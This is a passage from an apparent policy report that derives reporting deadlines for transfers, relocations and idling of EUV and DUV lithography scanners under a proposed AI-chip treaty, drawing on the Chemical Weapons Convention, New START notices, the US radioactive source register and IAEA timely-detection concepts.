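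Matching declarations from two parties would not reveal every transfer. When a company moves a scanner between its own plants in one country, there is no second party to report the move, so the inspectorate would need another source, such as the manufacturer or the firm that transported the machine. Two governments could also hide a transfer by both failing to report it. A country outside the treaty has no duty to report. In 2023, seven parties declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the Convention, and the OPCW could not expect matching declarations from those countries. The Convention avoids this problem for Schedule 1 chemicals by banning their transfer to countries outside it.

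The American definition of a domestic transfer would be too narrow for scanners. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) count only movement outside a facility's geographical boundary. A scanner's move to another building on the same site would go unreported, although it is a relocation under the definitions used here.

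A 30-day wait would usually do less harm to a chip factory than it did to the shellfish laboratories, which had run out of something they needed at once. A company selling a scanner can keep printing wafers with it until dismantling starts, and the buyer has normally planned the purchase months ahead. The wait would do more harm in an emergency, for instance if an earthquake damaged a fab and the operator wanted to borrow a scanner from a sister plant abroad. If the treaty covered individual modules, replacement parts would be more urgent still, since a broken module can stop a whole scanner.

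The parties should therefore agree on exceptions before the treaty takes effect, so that a factory does not spend two and a half years waiting for one. The saxitoxin exception is a good model because it removed the delay and kept the notice. Its conditions are a less reliable guide, because an inspector can weigh 5 milligrams but has to take the buyer's word that the toxin is for diagnosis. Purpose would be even harder to check for a scanner, because the same immersion machine can print chips for cars or for AI. An exception for scanners should depend on things inspectors can see, such as the serial number of the broken part and its return to the manufacturer.

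The ban on retransfer would not suit scanners, which can work for decades and have several owners, whereas a laboratory uses up a sample of toxin. If the Convention's wording applied, a Korean fab that had bought a scanner from the Netherlands could not sell it to a fab in Singapore. The reason for the ban still matters, because a government that approves a sale to one buyer has not approved a sale to the next. A treaty could allow resale if the new buyer's country is a party, both sides give notice, and the government that first exported the scanner receives a copy of the notice in time to object.

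Finally, the treaty's list of scanners will change, as Schedule 1 has. In November 2019 the parties added new groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020. Some facilities were already working with these chemicals and, under a strict reading of the 180-day rule, would have had to stop. The Secretariat instead let them continue if they updated their declarations by 2 October 2020.

A scanner treaty would face the same problem if it added an older DUV model to its list while some of those machines were already being packed. It could let those moves go ahead with a report on the day the listing took effect, and apply the full notice period to later ones. Without such a rule, a company with a scanner in transit that day would have missed a deadline that did not exist when it shipped the machine.

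## New START's notices for moving missiles and changing their status

A scanner registry would list individual machines, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention counts chemicals by weight. The registry's closest match in arms control is the database of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers that the United States and Russia kept under the New START treaty. Their presidents signed the treaty in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. For twelve years each government told the other when it moved a missile or took one out of service, usually within five days. Russia stopped in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

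### A list of numbered missiles

New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those out of service. A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that fires a missile. The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a number that inspectors could check against the database. The 1991 START treaty had required one only for missiles on mobile launchers. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government wrote for the Senate, a missile entered the database when it first left the factory, a silo when builders first installed and closed its door, and a bomber when it first came out of its assembly building.

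Under New START, the first stage of a missile that travels in pieces counted as the whole missile. For missiles that travel in launch canisters, a canister was presumed to hold a missile from the time it left the plant that loaded it until the missile was launched or removed for destruction. Scanners also travel in pieces, packed in crates. The parties to a scanner agreement could count one large module as the scanner, so that the registry would never show one machine in three places.

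The database also listed an object's home base separately from its current location. A bomber visiting another airfield was still "based" at its home field but "located" at the other one. A scanner on loan or away for repair could likewise be listed with both a home fab and a current address.

Apart from some test and training equipment, New START counted a missile as deployed if it was in or on a launcher, and a launcher as deployed if it held a missile. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* describes odd results of the 1991 treaty's looser rules. The United States had to count the empty silos of a missile it had retired, and 96 tubes on four submarines that could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Some missiles in a storage area counted as deployed while others in the same area did not.

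Idling also needs a physical test, but this is harder to devise because a scanner that has been stopped for a year looks much like one waiting for its next wafer. The test could use the exposure count, which inspectors would already record when they seal a scanner.

### Notice before the event, or within five days

The two governments sent their notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up in 1987.

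| Event | Deadline for the notice |
|---|---|
| A solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before |
| A missile or other item leaves or reaches a declared site | Within 5 days after |
| Crews load a missile into a launcher or take it out | Within 5 days after |
| Russia moves a missile to or from its test range in Kazakhstan | Within 5 days after |
| A government intends to convert or eliminate a weapon | At least 30 days before work starts |
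| That work starts, and later finishes | Within 5 days after each |
| A government launches a missile | At least 24 hours before, under a separate agreement of 1988 |
| Bombers hold a major exercise (one a year) | 14 days before, and within 48 hours after it ends |

Conversion means altering a weapon so that it no longer counts or counts differently. For example, a government could convert a nuclear bomber to carry only conventional weapons. Each government also sent a plan of the year's conversions and eliminations within 20 days of 1 January.

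The advance notices for production and elimination gave the other side time to watch. With 48 hours' warning, it could use satellites to check a missile's departure from the factory. The owner of a bomber had to cut it up somewhere other than its assembly joints and leave the wreckage in the open for 60 days. Inspectors had 30 days to visit a destroyed silo.

By contrast, a government could report a move between bases after the missile had arrived. The governments also agreed that truck-mounted missiles could leave their bases for field deployments without restriction. Such missiles are hard to find and therefore likely to survive a surprise attack, so their owner has less reason to fire first in a crisis. Advance notice of their movements would have undermined this advantage.

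A late report was tolerable because the treaty also restricted where the missile could go. Missiles out of their launchers could travel only between listed sites, for no more than 30 days at a time. Neither government could transfer these weapons to another country except under existing cooperation, which in practice meant American sales of submarine missiles to Britain. The United States had to report each of those transfers with the missile's identifier.

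Without such restrictions, a five-day reporting deadline would be too long for scanners, because a company could fly one to a country outside the treaty well before the report was due. But a 30-day limit on transit would be useful for scanners too, because failure to arrive would become a breach on a known date.

### One missile from factory to storage

Suppose Russia built a solid-fuelled missile for a truck launcher and planned to ship it from the factory at noon on 12 March 2014. It had to notify the United States by noon on 10 March, using Form 9. The form, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes online, has numbered fields for the type of missile, its identifier, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date of departure. American inspectors had no right to visit the factory, so the United States relied on satellites at this stage.

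Russia had until 11 April to get the missile to another site on the list. It arrived at a base on 20 March, and Russia had until 25 March to report it there as non-deployed on Form 3, the general form for database changes. On 2 April crews loaded it onto a truck launcher, which made both the missile and the launcher deployed. Russia had to report this by 7 April.

The United States could now check the entry in person, through up to ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. It had to announce the team's arrival in Russia at least 32 hours ahead, but the team normally waited until it had landed to name the base, and then did so within four hours. Inspectors then compared the missiles and launchers at the base with the declared figures and looked for any that Russia had not declared.

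On 14 September 2015 crews took the missile off its launcher for repair. This made both the missile and the launcher non-deployed, and Russia had to report the change by 19 September. The missile left for a storage site on 21 September, with the report due by 26 September, and arrived on 28 September, with the report due by 3 October. The Americans could inspect the storage site using one of their eight yearly "Type Two" inspections, which covered non-deployed weapons.

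Finally, Russia decided to destroy the missile, starting on 1 June 2016. Its notice of intent was due by 2 May, and its report that work had begun was due by 6 June. If the work finished on 8 June, its last report was due by 13 June. Inspectors could visit to confirm the destruction.

That makes nine notices for one missile in a little over two years, though one message could cover several missiles. Only the notices of the missile's departure from the factory and of the plan to destroy the missile had to arrive in advance. If Russia had later closed the storage site, the Americans could still have inspected it, much as nuclear inspectors keep checking closed plants. A fab that has sold its last scanner should likewise stay open to inspection.

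### Single notices and the half-yearly database

Each government sent the other its full data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, then updated all of it every six months. The six-month periods began on 1 March and 1 September, and each update was due within 30 days after a period ended. Without notices of individual moves, the other government's records could have listed a missile that moved on 1 March 2014 at its old location until 30 September, 213 days later.

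A wrong or missing notice could make every later count for that base wrong too. Form 3 offered some protection, because the sender had to give the new total as well as the change. Senders also numbered their messages in sequence each year and cited earlier messages on the same matter, so the receiving side could spot a missing one. If something was unclear, the receiving side asked for clarification, and the sender had to provide it. The half-yearly exchange corrected remaining errors by giving both sides a fresh full list to compare with the running one.

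If individual notices kept a scanner registry current in the same way, a full declaration twice a year might be enough. That would mean less paperwork than the 90-day chip register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

By February 2023 the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notices, or about 2,100 a year, according to the US State Department. They had also carried out 328 inspections. Some notices covered administrative matters, such as the flight plans of inspection aircraft, so dividing the total by the number of weapons would overstate the reports per weapon.

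### What happened after Russia suspended the treaty

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic but kept exchanging notices and data. The treaty let a government temporarily exempt a site from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The negotiators expected exemptions to be rare and had in mind events such as natural disasters. In August 2022 Russia used this clause to exempt all its sites, arguing that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

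Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed a government to withdraw on three months' notice but made no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia still stopped sending notices and half-yearly data. Iran had made a similar claim about its nuclear reporting rules in 2007, which the text of those rules did not support either.

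In response, the United States withheld its own half-yearly data in March, stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers from 1 June, and refused to host Russian inspectors. Washington described these steps as reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. In May it published its own totals, 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and called on Russia to do the same, but Russia did not.

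Withholding notices put some pressure on Russia, but it gave the United States no information about Russian missiles. It would work even worse in a scanner treaty with many members. If China stopped reporting its scanners and the United States did the same, the inspectorate would lose track of both fleets, and Japan and the Netherlands would lose information without having broken any rule. The treaty should keep every other party's reporting duty in force after a breach. Those parties could respond better by stopping sales and servicing of scanners in the country that had stopped reporting.

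A scanner treaty would also need a tighter exemption clause. An earthquake might justify closing one fab to inspectors for a month, but an exemption should name the site, have an end date and leave the duty to report in place.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the two governments extended New START by five years in February 2021. The treaty allowed no further extension, and the encyclopedia article *New START* gives its expiry date as 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but his offer did not include notices or inspections.

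As of early December 2026, nothing appears to have replaced the notices on moves and status. The separate agreements on missile launches and major bomber exercises did not expire with New START. They can stop one side from mistaking a test for an attack, but they do not show where a missile is stored. Each government has gone back to using its satellites and other intelligence for that.

### Two arsenals and many private fleets

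Under New START, each government owned the missiles it reported on. Scanners belong to private companies in many countries. A company might move one without telling its government, so the duty to report has to start with the company.

Armed forces also have to collect reports from the people who move the equipment, so the difference is smaller than it looks. *Administrative Tools*, part of a US Air Force instruction written for the 1991 treaty, describes how the Air Force did this. Staff used a log to track each item from the start of a move to the end and to warn reporting offices when a notice would be due. A central office then sent the notice, after removing the serial numbers that the Air Force used for its own tracking and the treaty did not require.

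For scanners, the fabs would keep the logs and the national authority would act as the central office. The Air Force could order a unit to report on time, but the authority would need a law, penalties and a way to detect missing reports. It would also have to deal with firms that merge, go bankrupt or sell a fab with the scanners inside. New START offers no model for the sale of a fab, because nobody bought or sold missile bases. The reports that both sides file for chemical transfers are a better model.

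New START's five-day deadline was enough for notices that passed through a single chain of command. Scanner notices would involve both companies and national authorities, so they would need staggered deadlines like those in the nuclear and chemical rules.

Private ownership could also make cheating easier to catch. Under New START, each government wrote its own notices and stood to gain from a false one. A company that hides a scanner may be deceiving its own government, which then has reason to help the inspectors. This would not apply to a state-owned chipmaker acting on its government's instructions. The inspectorate would then face the same problem the Americans had with Russia, but with little help from satellites, so it would need seals or more inspections per site than New START allowed.

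New START barred each government from publishing the other's identifiers, coordinates and site diagrams unless both agreed, but let either publish the overall totals. A scanner inspectorate could likewise publish how many scanners of each type a country had and keep their addresses and serial numbers confidential. In a country with only one or two advanced fabs, even the national total could reveal a company's capacity, so the inspectorate might have to publish some figures for a whole region instead of a single country.

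## The US register of radioactive sources and its next-day deadline

Under New START, two governments reported on their own weapons. The best working example of a register of numbered objects owned by private companies is the National Source Tracking System, a database in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records the country's most dangerous radioactive sources. These are sealed capsules of radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to look for flaws inside welds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might put one in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material.

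The register covers the two most dangerous of five categories of radioactive source. Someone who handles a Category 1 source without protection is likely to suffer permanent injury within minutes and could die within an hour. Category 2 sources can kill within hours or days. A Category 3 source may cause permanent injury after several hours but is unlikely to kill, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

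Before the register, regulators knew the maximum each company was licensed to hold, but often not what it actually held. In November 2003 regulators asked about 2,600 licence holders to list their sources voluntarily, and more than half reported having some in the top two categories. The list covered holdings at only one point in time. In 2005 Congress ordered a permanent register and gave companies up to seven days to report a change of possession. The NRC chose a shorter deadline, as it explained in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2006).

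### Five events and one business day

The eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* (10 CFR 20.2207) lists five events and requires a report on each by the close of the next business day.

| Event | Who reports | Main details, besides the company's name and licence number |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker | Make, model, serial number, material, strength, date |
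| Transfer | The sender | The source's identity and strength, the recipient and its licence number, shipping date, estimated arrival date |
| Receipt | The recipient | The source's identity and strength, the sender and its licence number, date of receipt |
| Disassembly | The company that takes the source apart | The source's identity and strength, date |
| Disposal | The disposal company | Waste manifest and container numbers, date, method |

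Suppose a manufacturer in Massachusetts ships a source to a weld-inspection company in Texas on Friday 2 June 2028. The manufacturer has until the close of business on Monday 5 June to report the shipment. If the source arrives on Tuesday, the Texas company has until Wednesday to report receiving it. If the two reports do not match, the system raises an alarm.

Some companies asked for three to five days because the one employee who files such reports might be away. The NRC refused, saying that with a longer period the recipient might report a source before the sender did. This is less likely under the next-day rule but still possible, because an overnight delivery can arrive before the sender's report is due.

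The draft rule did not list disassembly as an event to report. One company told the NRC that it had taken apart 1,809 cobalt sources in the previous year and made new ones from the metal, and that the draft had no suitable way to report this. The NRC added disassembly to the list. Fabs and refurbishers may know of similar gaps in a list of scanner events. For example, a fab might strip one old scanner to repair another.

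A company that discovers an error or a missed report has five business days to correct it. Every January, each company also compares the register's list with its own inventory, resolves any differences and confirms by 31 January that the data are correct. Companies do not need to do an extra physical count for this, because other rules already require one at least once a year. The NRC considered requiring two people to check each report before a company sent it, but decided that this would burden small firms too much.

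### Moves within one company and sources in storage

A company need not report moving a source between places of use covered by the same licence, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*, although the NRC encourages it to update the address if the move will be long-term. It must report a transfer from one licence to another, even if it holds both. It must also report sending a source to the manufacturer, even for a day's maintenance, because the manufacturer has its own licence.

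The register is therefore better at showing who has a source than where it is. The January check compares models and serial numbers, so it may not reveal that a source has moved to another of the company's buildings, and the address could stay out of date for years. That would not be good enough for scanners, because inspectors need to know where each one is.

The NRC also asked whether companies should report taking a source to a temporary job site. Weld inspectors may visit eight sites in a day. One company estimated that it would have to file 41,250 extra reports a year, more than twice the current national total, although one report can cover several sources. A state regulator supported the idea because security at such sites could easily fail and the reports would show which sources were on the roads. The NRC rejected the idea because a source would usually have moved on before anyone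 could use the entry. This objection hardly applies to scanners, which usually stay in one place for years.

Sources in long-term storage remain on the register, and their owners must confirm them every January. However, companies do not have to report when they stop or resume using a source, so the rule offers no model for reporting idling and reactivation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the NRC assess ways to shorten the time companies keep sources they no longer use. Its suggestions include time limits and fees, and NRC officials said in July 2024 that they would evaluate both.

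### Advance notice of the largest shipments

A separate rule, 10 CFR 37.77, requires companies that ship Category 1 quantities to notify the NRC and the governor of each state on the route at least four days ahead, or seven if they send the notice by post. Importers of Category 1 and 2 material also tell the NRC in advance when they expect it to arrive.

Advance notice gives state officials and the police time to prepare for a dangerous load. A next-day report to the register does not, because the source may already have arrived when the report is due. The NRC acknowledged in 2006 that the register would not itself make sources physically more secure, and it lists planning and coordination for shipments as a separate control. The register does, however, record who actually sent and received the source, while an advance notice gives only the plan.

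Most Category 2 shipments within the country have to be reported only to the register. Telling governors about every shipment of a weld-inspection source would presumably make the important notices harder to spot. The NRC requires more notice for more dangerous sources, much as the chemical rules require advance notice for Schedule 1 but only yearly totals for Schedules 2 and 3.

### How well the register works

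Reporting to the register was due to begin in November 2007, but the NRC (2007) postponed it to 31 January 2009. An older NRC summary gives more than 76,000 sources and about 1,400 licence holders. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) gives about 80,000 sources and 960 licence holders. About 180 of the 960 hold NRC licences, and the rest hold licences from the 40 states that license sources themselves. All of them report to the same national database.

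The NRC's *Information Collection* (2026) estimates that 977 companies and institutions will submit 17,825 responses a year, taking 2,181 hours in total. That averages about seven minutes per response and just over two hours a year per respondent. The NRC chose not to charge companies for the system through its annual fees.

The NRC does not appear to publish how many reports arrive late or contain errors, how often the mismatch alarm goes off, or how many differences companies find each January. Inspectors check compliance during routine visits, and violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties, but without those figures outsiders cannot tell how well companies meet the next-day deadline. The OPCW publishes its discrepancy figures, even though they are poor. A scanner inspectorate should also publish its totals of late and unmatched reports, since these would not reveal where any machine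 was.

Auditors have mostly criticised the register for what it leaves out. In February 2006 the NRC's Inspector General warned that the register might not account for all the material that posed a risk. The NRC's *U.S. Government Accountability Office Recommendations Addressing the Security of Radiological Sources* lists seven open priority recommendations from four GAO reports on Category 3 sources, security measures, licence checks and sources no longer in use.

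Companies with Category 2 sources must physically check every week that the sources are still there, which limits how long a theft by an employee could go unnoticed. The NRC estimates that this takes about 700 companies an hour a week each, or 36,400 hours a year in total. That is about 17 times as long as all the reporting to the register takes.

In April 2026 the NRC proposed ending the weekly check, which would save companies about $3.2 million a year. It argued that people use many of these sources every day and would notice if one was missing, and that companies must still detect unauthorised removal. The argument is reasonable for a weld-inspection source that goes out each morning but weaker for one in a storeroom. A fab would notice at once if a working scanner was missing, but a crated scanner is more like the source in the storeroom, so it would be more useful for inspectors to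 visit warehouses.

The proposal would leave the advance notice of shipments unchanged. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave 27 October 2026 as the publication date for the final version. The next-day reporting rule was still in force in July 2026, when the NRC also proposed revising its general radiation-protection standards.

### The dispute over smaller sources

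Regulators have argued since 2005 about whether to add Category 3 sources to the register. Category 3 runs from a tenth of the Category 2 threshold up to that threshold, so ten of its weakest sources, or two of its strongest, together contain enough radioactive material to reach Category 2.

Supporters said that somebody could collect smaller sources until they were as dangerous as a large one. The GAO reported in 2005 that nearly all the sites where the Department of Energy had recovered unwanted sources held only sources too small for the planned register, but their combined risk was high enough for the department to collect them. Scrap-metal firms were worried because smaller sources are more likely to end up in scrap, and a steel mill that melts one faces an expensive clean-up.

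Most of the 24 people and organisations that commented opposed the extension, and six supported it. One company expected to file more than 7,000 extra reports a year. Others pointed out that many Category 3 sources are in factory gauges whose owners do not realise they hold a radioactive-materials licence. They said these owners were unlikely to report on time and that their mistakes would make the database less reliable. Opponents also noted that the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources recommends a national register only for Categories 1 and 2.

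At seven minutes each, the 7,000 reports would take one employee about half a year, a real but modest burden for a company that trades in thousands of sources. The point about gauge owners is stronger, because a register depends on people knowing that they have to report.

The NRC said in 2006 that it lacked the data to decide whether to add Category 3 sources to the register. That June the Commission told its staff to survey smaller sources and draft a rule to include Category 3, but no such rule took effect. In 2016 the GAO reported that its undercover investigators had obtained a licence for a company that existed only on paper, then arranged purchases of Category 3 material that would have added up to a Category 2 quantity. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, explained this risk at the time. The GAO recommended adding Category 3 to the register. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed,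 and formed a working group with the states to study the question. In April 2020 the head of the GAO wrote to the NRC's chairman about recommendations the NRC had still not carried out, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020).

The Commission eventually accepted its staff's advice not to add Category 3 sources to the register, and not to impose security rules to stop companies accumulating them. In December 2022 the staff proposed a narrower rule, which would have required anyone transferring a Category 3 quantity to first check the buyer's licence with the NRC's online system or the authority that issued it. In March 2024 the Commission said it was "unable to reach a decision", so the proposal failed, and the NRC formally dropped it on 2 April (Federal Register, 2024).

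The licence check would have dealt more directly with the GAO's undercover purchases, because a seller would have had to check before handing over the source. Under an extended register, a sale on a forged licence might have raised an alarm the next day, after the buyer already had the source. The register would have been more useful for spotting a company with a genuine licence that bought from several sellers and built up more than it was allowed to hold.

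Older DUV scanners are the equivalent of Category 3 sources. One may matter little, but a fab with 30 can do a good deal of multi-patterning. The NRC objected to registering small sources only when a company's combined total passed the threshold, because sources would enter and leave the register as companies bought and sold them. A scanner treaty can avoid this by listing every machine of a given model, however few a company owns, and letting the inspectorate add up each company's holdings. The parties should also agree on which models to include before the treaty takes effect. The United States has debated adding Category 3 sources to its register for two decades without doing so, even with a single national regulator in charge.

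### What a next-day report would miss for a scanner

A next-day deadline doesn't delay business. If a fab needed to borrow a scanner after an earthquake, the lender could ship it at once and report the next day, without an emergency exception. The deadline also suits unplanned events, and the two reports provide evidence that a shipment was sent and arrived.

For a radioactive source, the dates of shipping and receipt matter most, because the source is dangerous throughout the journey and usually ready for use on arrival. A scanner's transfer has many more stages, from dismantling to requalification, and may take weeks. If a scanner register used the US deadline, "the next business day after the transaction", it would be unclear which stage counted as the transaction.

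If the deadline were counted from when the scanner left the building, even a next-day report would come too late to stop a shipment to a country outside the treaty. A scanner flown out on a Friday evening would not have to be reported until Monday. The American system also requires a company to report an export, but the foreign buyer does not report to the NRC, so the register has no second report to compare with the company's.

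A next-day report of receipt would be early enough, since it would arrive during installation. But the US rule requires no report of any later event, so the registry would show a scanner as received whether it was still in crates or had been printing wafers for a month.

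## Triggers, lead times and recipients for scanners

None of the six systems would suit scanners unchanged, but a comparison of their deadlines shows which parts a treaty could borrow.

### Six systems compared

| System | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports | Who receives | How somebody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's tracking of EUV scanners | A lost connection, odd behaviour or a request for engineers | None, since alerts are automatic | The data link and ASML's staff | ASML | Nobody outside ASML does |
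| Nuclear design information | A decision to build or alter a plant | At once, with full details 180 days before construction and before material arrives | The government | IAEA | Inspectors compare the building with the drawings |
| Nuclear shipments | A signed contract or an expected delivery | Two weeks before packing, or seven days before unpacking | Both governments | IAEA | Inspection, seals and matching of monthly reports |
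| Schedule 1 chemicals | A planned transfer abroad | 30 days before, then a yearly declaration | Both governments | OPCW | Matching of the two governments' reports |
| New START | A missile's move or change of status | Usually within 5 days after | The government that owns it | The other government | Satellites and up to 18 inspections a year |
| US radioactive sources | Manufacture, transfer, receipt, disassembly or disposal | The next business day | Each company | NRC | Automatic matching and a yearly stock check |

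The deadlines differ mainly because the recipients use the information differently. IAEA inspectors may want to seal uranium before it leaves a factory, whereas the New START governments could check each other's bases later. The NRC's register only has to show who holds a radioactive source.

Because plans change, the nuclear and chemical rules require advance notice and a later monthly or yearly report of what actually moved. A scanner treaty needs both.

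The rules for nuclear material, chemicals and radioactive sources require both sides to report a transfer. New START normally required only one report, because the weapons did not change owners. ASML's tracking does not rely on filed reports, so an operator cannot defeat it simply by failing to report, but outsiders cannot check the result. Of these systems, only New START required prompt notice whenever a listed object went out of service or returned to it.

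### Two timing conditions

Advance notification lets inspectors watch a move, record the scanner's serial number and main modules before engineers take it apart, and then seal the crates. Any report, even a late one, also limits how long the registry shows the wrong address. These two purposes lead to different deadlines.

To witness a move, inspectors have to receive the notice, decide to go, and arrive before dismantling starts:

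*lead time > forwarding time + processing time + travel time*

Forwarding time is how long the national authority takes to pass on a company's notice. American companies must report 20 days before they pack nuclear material for export and 12 days before they unpack an import, according to the NRC's *Timing of advance notification*. That leaves American officials five or six days to pass on the notice before the IAEA's deadlines.

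Getting an inspector to a site can take much longer than the flight. Under the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a government has 30 days to accept or reject each inspector the agency proposes, and has to issue visas as quickly as possible. A scanner inspectorate that proposed a new inspector for every move would miss most moves even with a month's notice. It would need a pool of inspectors already approved by each government and holding long-term visas.

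For the second purpose, inspectors have to find out where a scanner really is before it has made enough chips to matter:

*reporting delay + checking time < installation time + requalification time + production time*

The reporting delay runs from the scanner's departure to the company's report, and the checking time runs from that report to an inspection of the new address.

This condition adapts the nuclear idea of timely detection. The IAEA's glossary sets a "significant quantity" for each material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and a conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb components. The conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time inspectors allow for detecting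 a diversion should roughly equal the conversion time.

The IAEA's estimates are cautious. The agency assumes that the country has already built the conversion plant, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb, and it leaves out the time needed to move the material. The same caution for scanners would mean assuming that the new cleanroom is ready, the engineers are trained and every other machine in the fab is running. The calculation below therefore leaves out shipping time and the weeks a wafer spends in other machines.

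A treaty would also need its own significant quantity. The IAEA can base its figure on how much plutonium a bomb needs, but no physical threshold separates a harmless number of AI chips from a dangerous one. The example uses 10,000 large AI chips, about one in 2,000 of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The parties might well choose a different number, and a lower one would shorten every deadline that follows.

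### One EUV scanner and one DUV scanner

ASML does not appear to have published its fastest installation and requalification times, so the figures in this table are assumptions. They are meant to reflect fast work rather than typical work, and negotiators should replace them with engineers' estimates.

| Step | EUV scanner | DUV immersion scanner |
|---|---|---|
| National authority forwards the report | 5 days | 5 days |
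| Inspectorate processes it | 7 days | 3 days |
| Inspectors travel | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total checking time | 19 days | 15 days |
| Installation | 35 days | 10 days |
| Requalification | 14 days | 7 days |
| Printing 10,000 usable chips | 2 days | 5 days |
| Total time to a significant number of chips | 51 days | 22 days |

The inspectorate gets longer to process a notice about an EUV scanner because its inspectors would have more crates to list and seal.

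The production times also assume that 60 large chips fit on a wafer and half of them work. At the theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year, a DUV scanner makes about 6,600 exposures a day. If each wafer needs 100 exposures, that is 66 wafers and nearly 2,000 usable chips a day, so the scanner needs about five days to make 10,000 chips. If an EUV scanner makes 4,000 exposures a day and each wafer needs 20 of them, with the fab's DUV scanners printing the other layers, that is 200 wafers and 6,000 usable chips a day, so the EUV scanner needs just under two days.

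To satisfy the first condition, a company must give more than 19 days' notice for the EUV scanner and more than 15 for the DUV scanner. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 30-day notice period would leave 11 days to spare for the EUV scanner, and the American nuclear rule's 20-day period would leave five for the DUV scanner. If a Japanese company planned to start dismantling a DUV scanner on 1 March 2029, it would report by 9 February. Its national authority would forward the notice by 14 February, and inspectors could reach the fab by 24 February.

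To satisfy the second, inspectors must check the new address less than 51 days after the EUV scanner leaves and less than 22 days after the DUV scanner does. The next table shows when they would check it under three reporting rules. For the yearly declaration, the table uses the chemical rule's deadline of 90 days after the end of the year and assumes the worst case, a scanner that leaves on 1 January.

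| Reporting rule | Can inspectors watch the dismantling? | EUV scanner checked by (limit: day 51) | DUV scanner checked by (limit: day 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days ahead | Yes | 11 days before dismantling | 15 days before dismantling |
| 5 days after departure | No | Day 24 | Day 20 |
| Yearly declaration | No | Day 473 | Day 469 |

Yearly declarations are far too infrequent, because the DUV scanner could print for 452 days before an inspector arrived. At the theoretical maximum, that is enough time to make almost 900,000 chips. Real output would be much lower, but still many times the limit.

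The five-day rule passes, but with only two days to spare for the DUV scanner. If engineers could install the machine in five days instead of ten, the limit would drop to day 17 and the five-day rule would fail. Even the next-day deadline would pass by only one day for a scanner that left on a Tuesday, and it would fail by one day for a scanner that left on a Friday, because the report would not be due until Monday.

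The second condition is easier to meet for the more powerful machine, the EUV scanner, because it takes so long to install. On these numbers, a company could report the scanner's move a month late and inspectors would still be in time. That would be a poor reason to relax the rule, because the 35-day installation is the least certain figure in the calculation. Once running, the EUV scanner also makes three times as many chips a day, so each further day of delay would allow more chips to be made before inspectors arrive.

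The second condition also assumes that somebody reports the move, even if the address is false. If the company doesn't report it, the delay lasts until a buyer, a service firm or a routine inspection reveals that the scanner has gone. That is a reason to collect reports from more than one source.

### A rule for each event

The schedule below is derived from the two conditions and the six systems, and does not appear in any treaty or published proposal. Its numbers depend on the assumptions above. The deadlines apply to companies' reports to their national authority, which would have five days to forward an advance notification.

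| Event | EUV scanner | DUV scanner | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer that moves the scanner to another country in the treaty, or to a new operator's site | When the parties sign the contract, and at least 30 days before dismantling | The same, but at least 20 days | Seller and buyer |
| Transfer to a country outside the treaty | At least 60 days before dismantling | At least 60 days before dismantling | Seller, with the export licence |
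| Transfer with the scanner left in place | Next business day | Next business day | Both parties to the sale or lease |
| Relocation between sites | At least 30 days before dismantling | At least 20 days before dismantling | Sending and receiving sites |
| Move between listed buildings on one site | Monthly statement | Monthly statement | Operator |
| Move within one building | Next half-yearly declaration | Next half-yearly declaration | Operator |
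| Idling | Within 5 days after the set period ends | Within 30 days after the set period ends | Operator |
| Reactivation, or unpacking a stored scanner | At least 20 days before | At least 10 days before | Operator |

After every transfer or relocation, the sender would also confirm the departure and the recipient would confirm the arrival, each by the next business day. The inspectorate could then see whether the move had gone ahead as planned. If the arrival confirmation did not come on the expected date, the inspectorate could ask about it the following day.

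*Transfers.* The notice period for a sale starts when the contract is signed, and notice must also be given a minimum time before dismantling. If a company moves a scanner to its own subsidiary abroad without a contract, only that minimum would apply.

If a scanner is sold to a country outside the treaty, a report sent after the sale cannot satisfy the second condition. Inspectors may never get access to the new address, so checking could take indefinitely. The 60 days' notice gives inspectors 30 days to examine the machine and other governments 30 days to object. The inspectorate could not forbid the sale, but the government that issued the export licence could withdraw the licence.

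Notice is much less urgent when a scanner changes owners without moving, because the registry still shows the right address. The inspectorate mainly needs to know who will answer its questions and send the next report. The American chemical rules accept notice of a site's sale up to 30 days afterwards, but notice within a day is realistic here because the contract already names both parties and the date.

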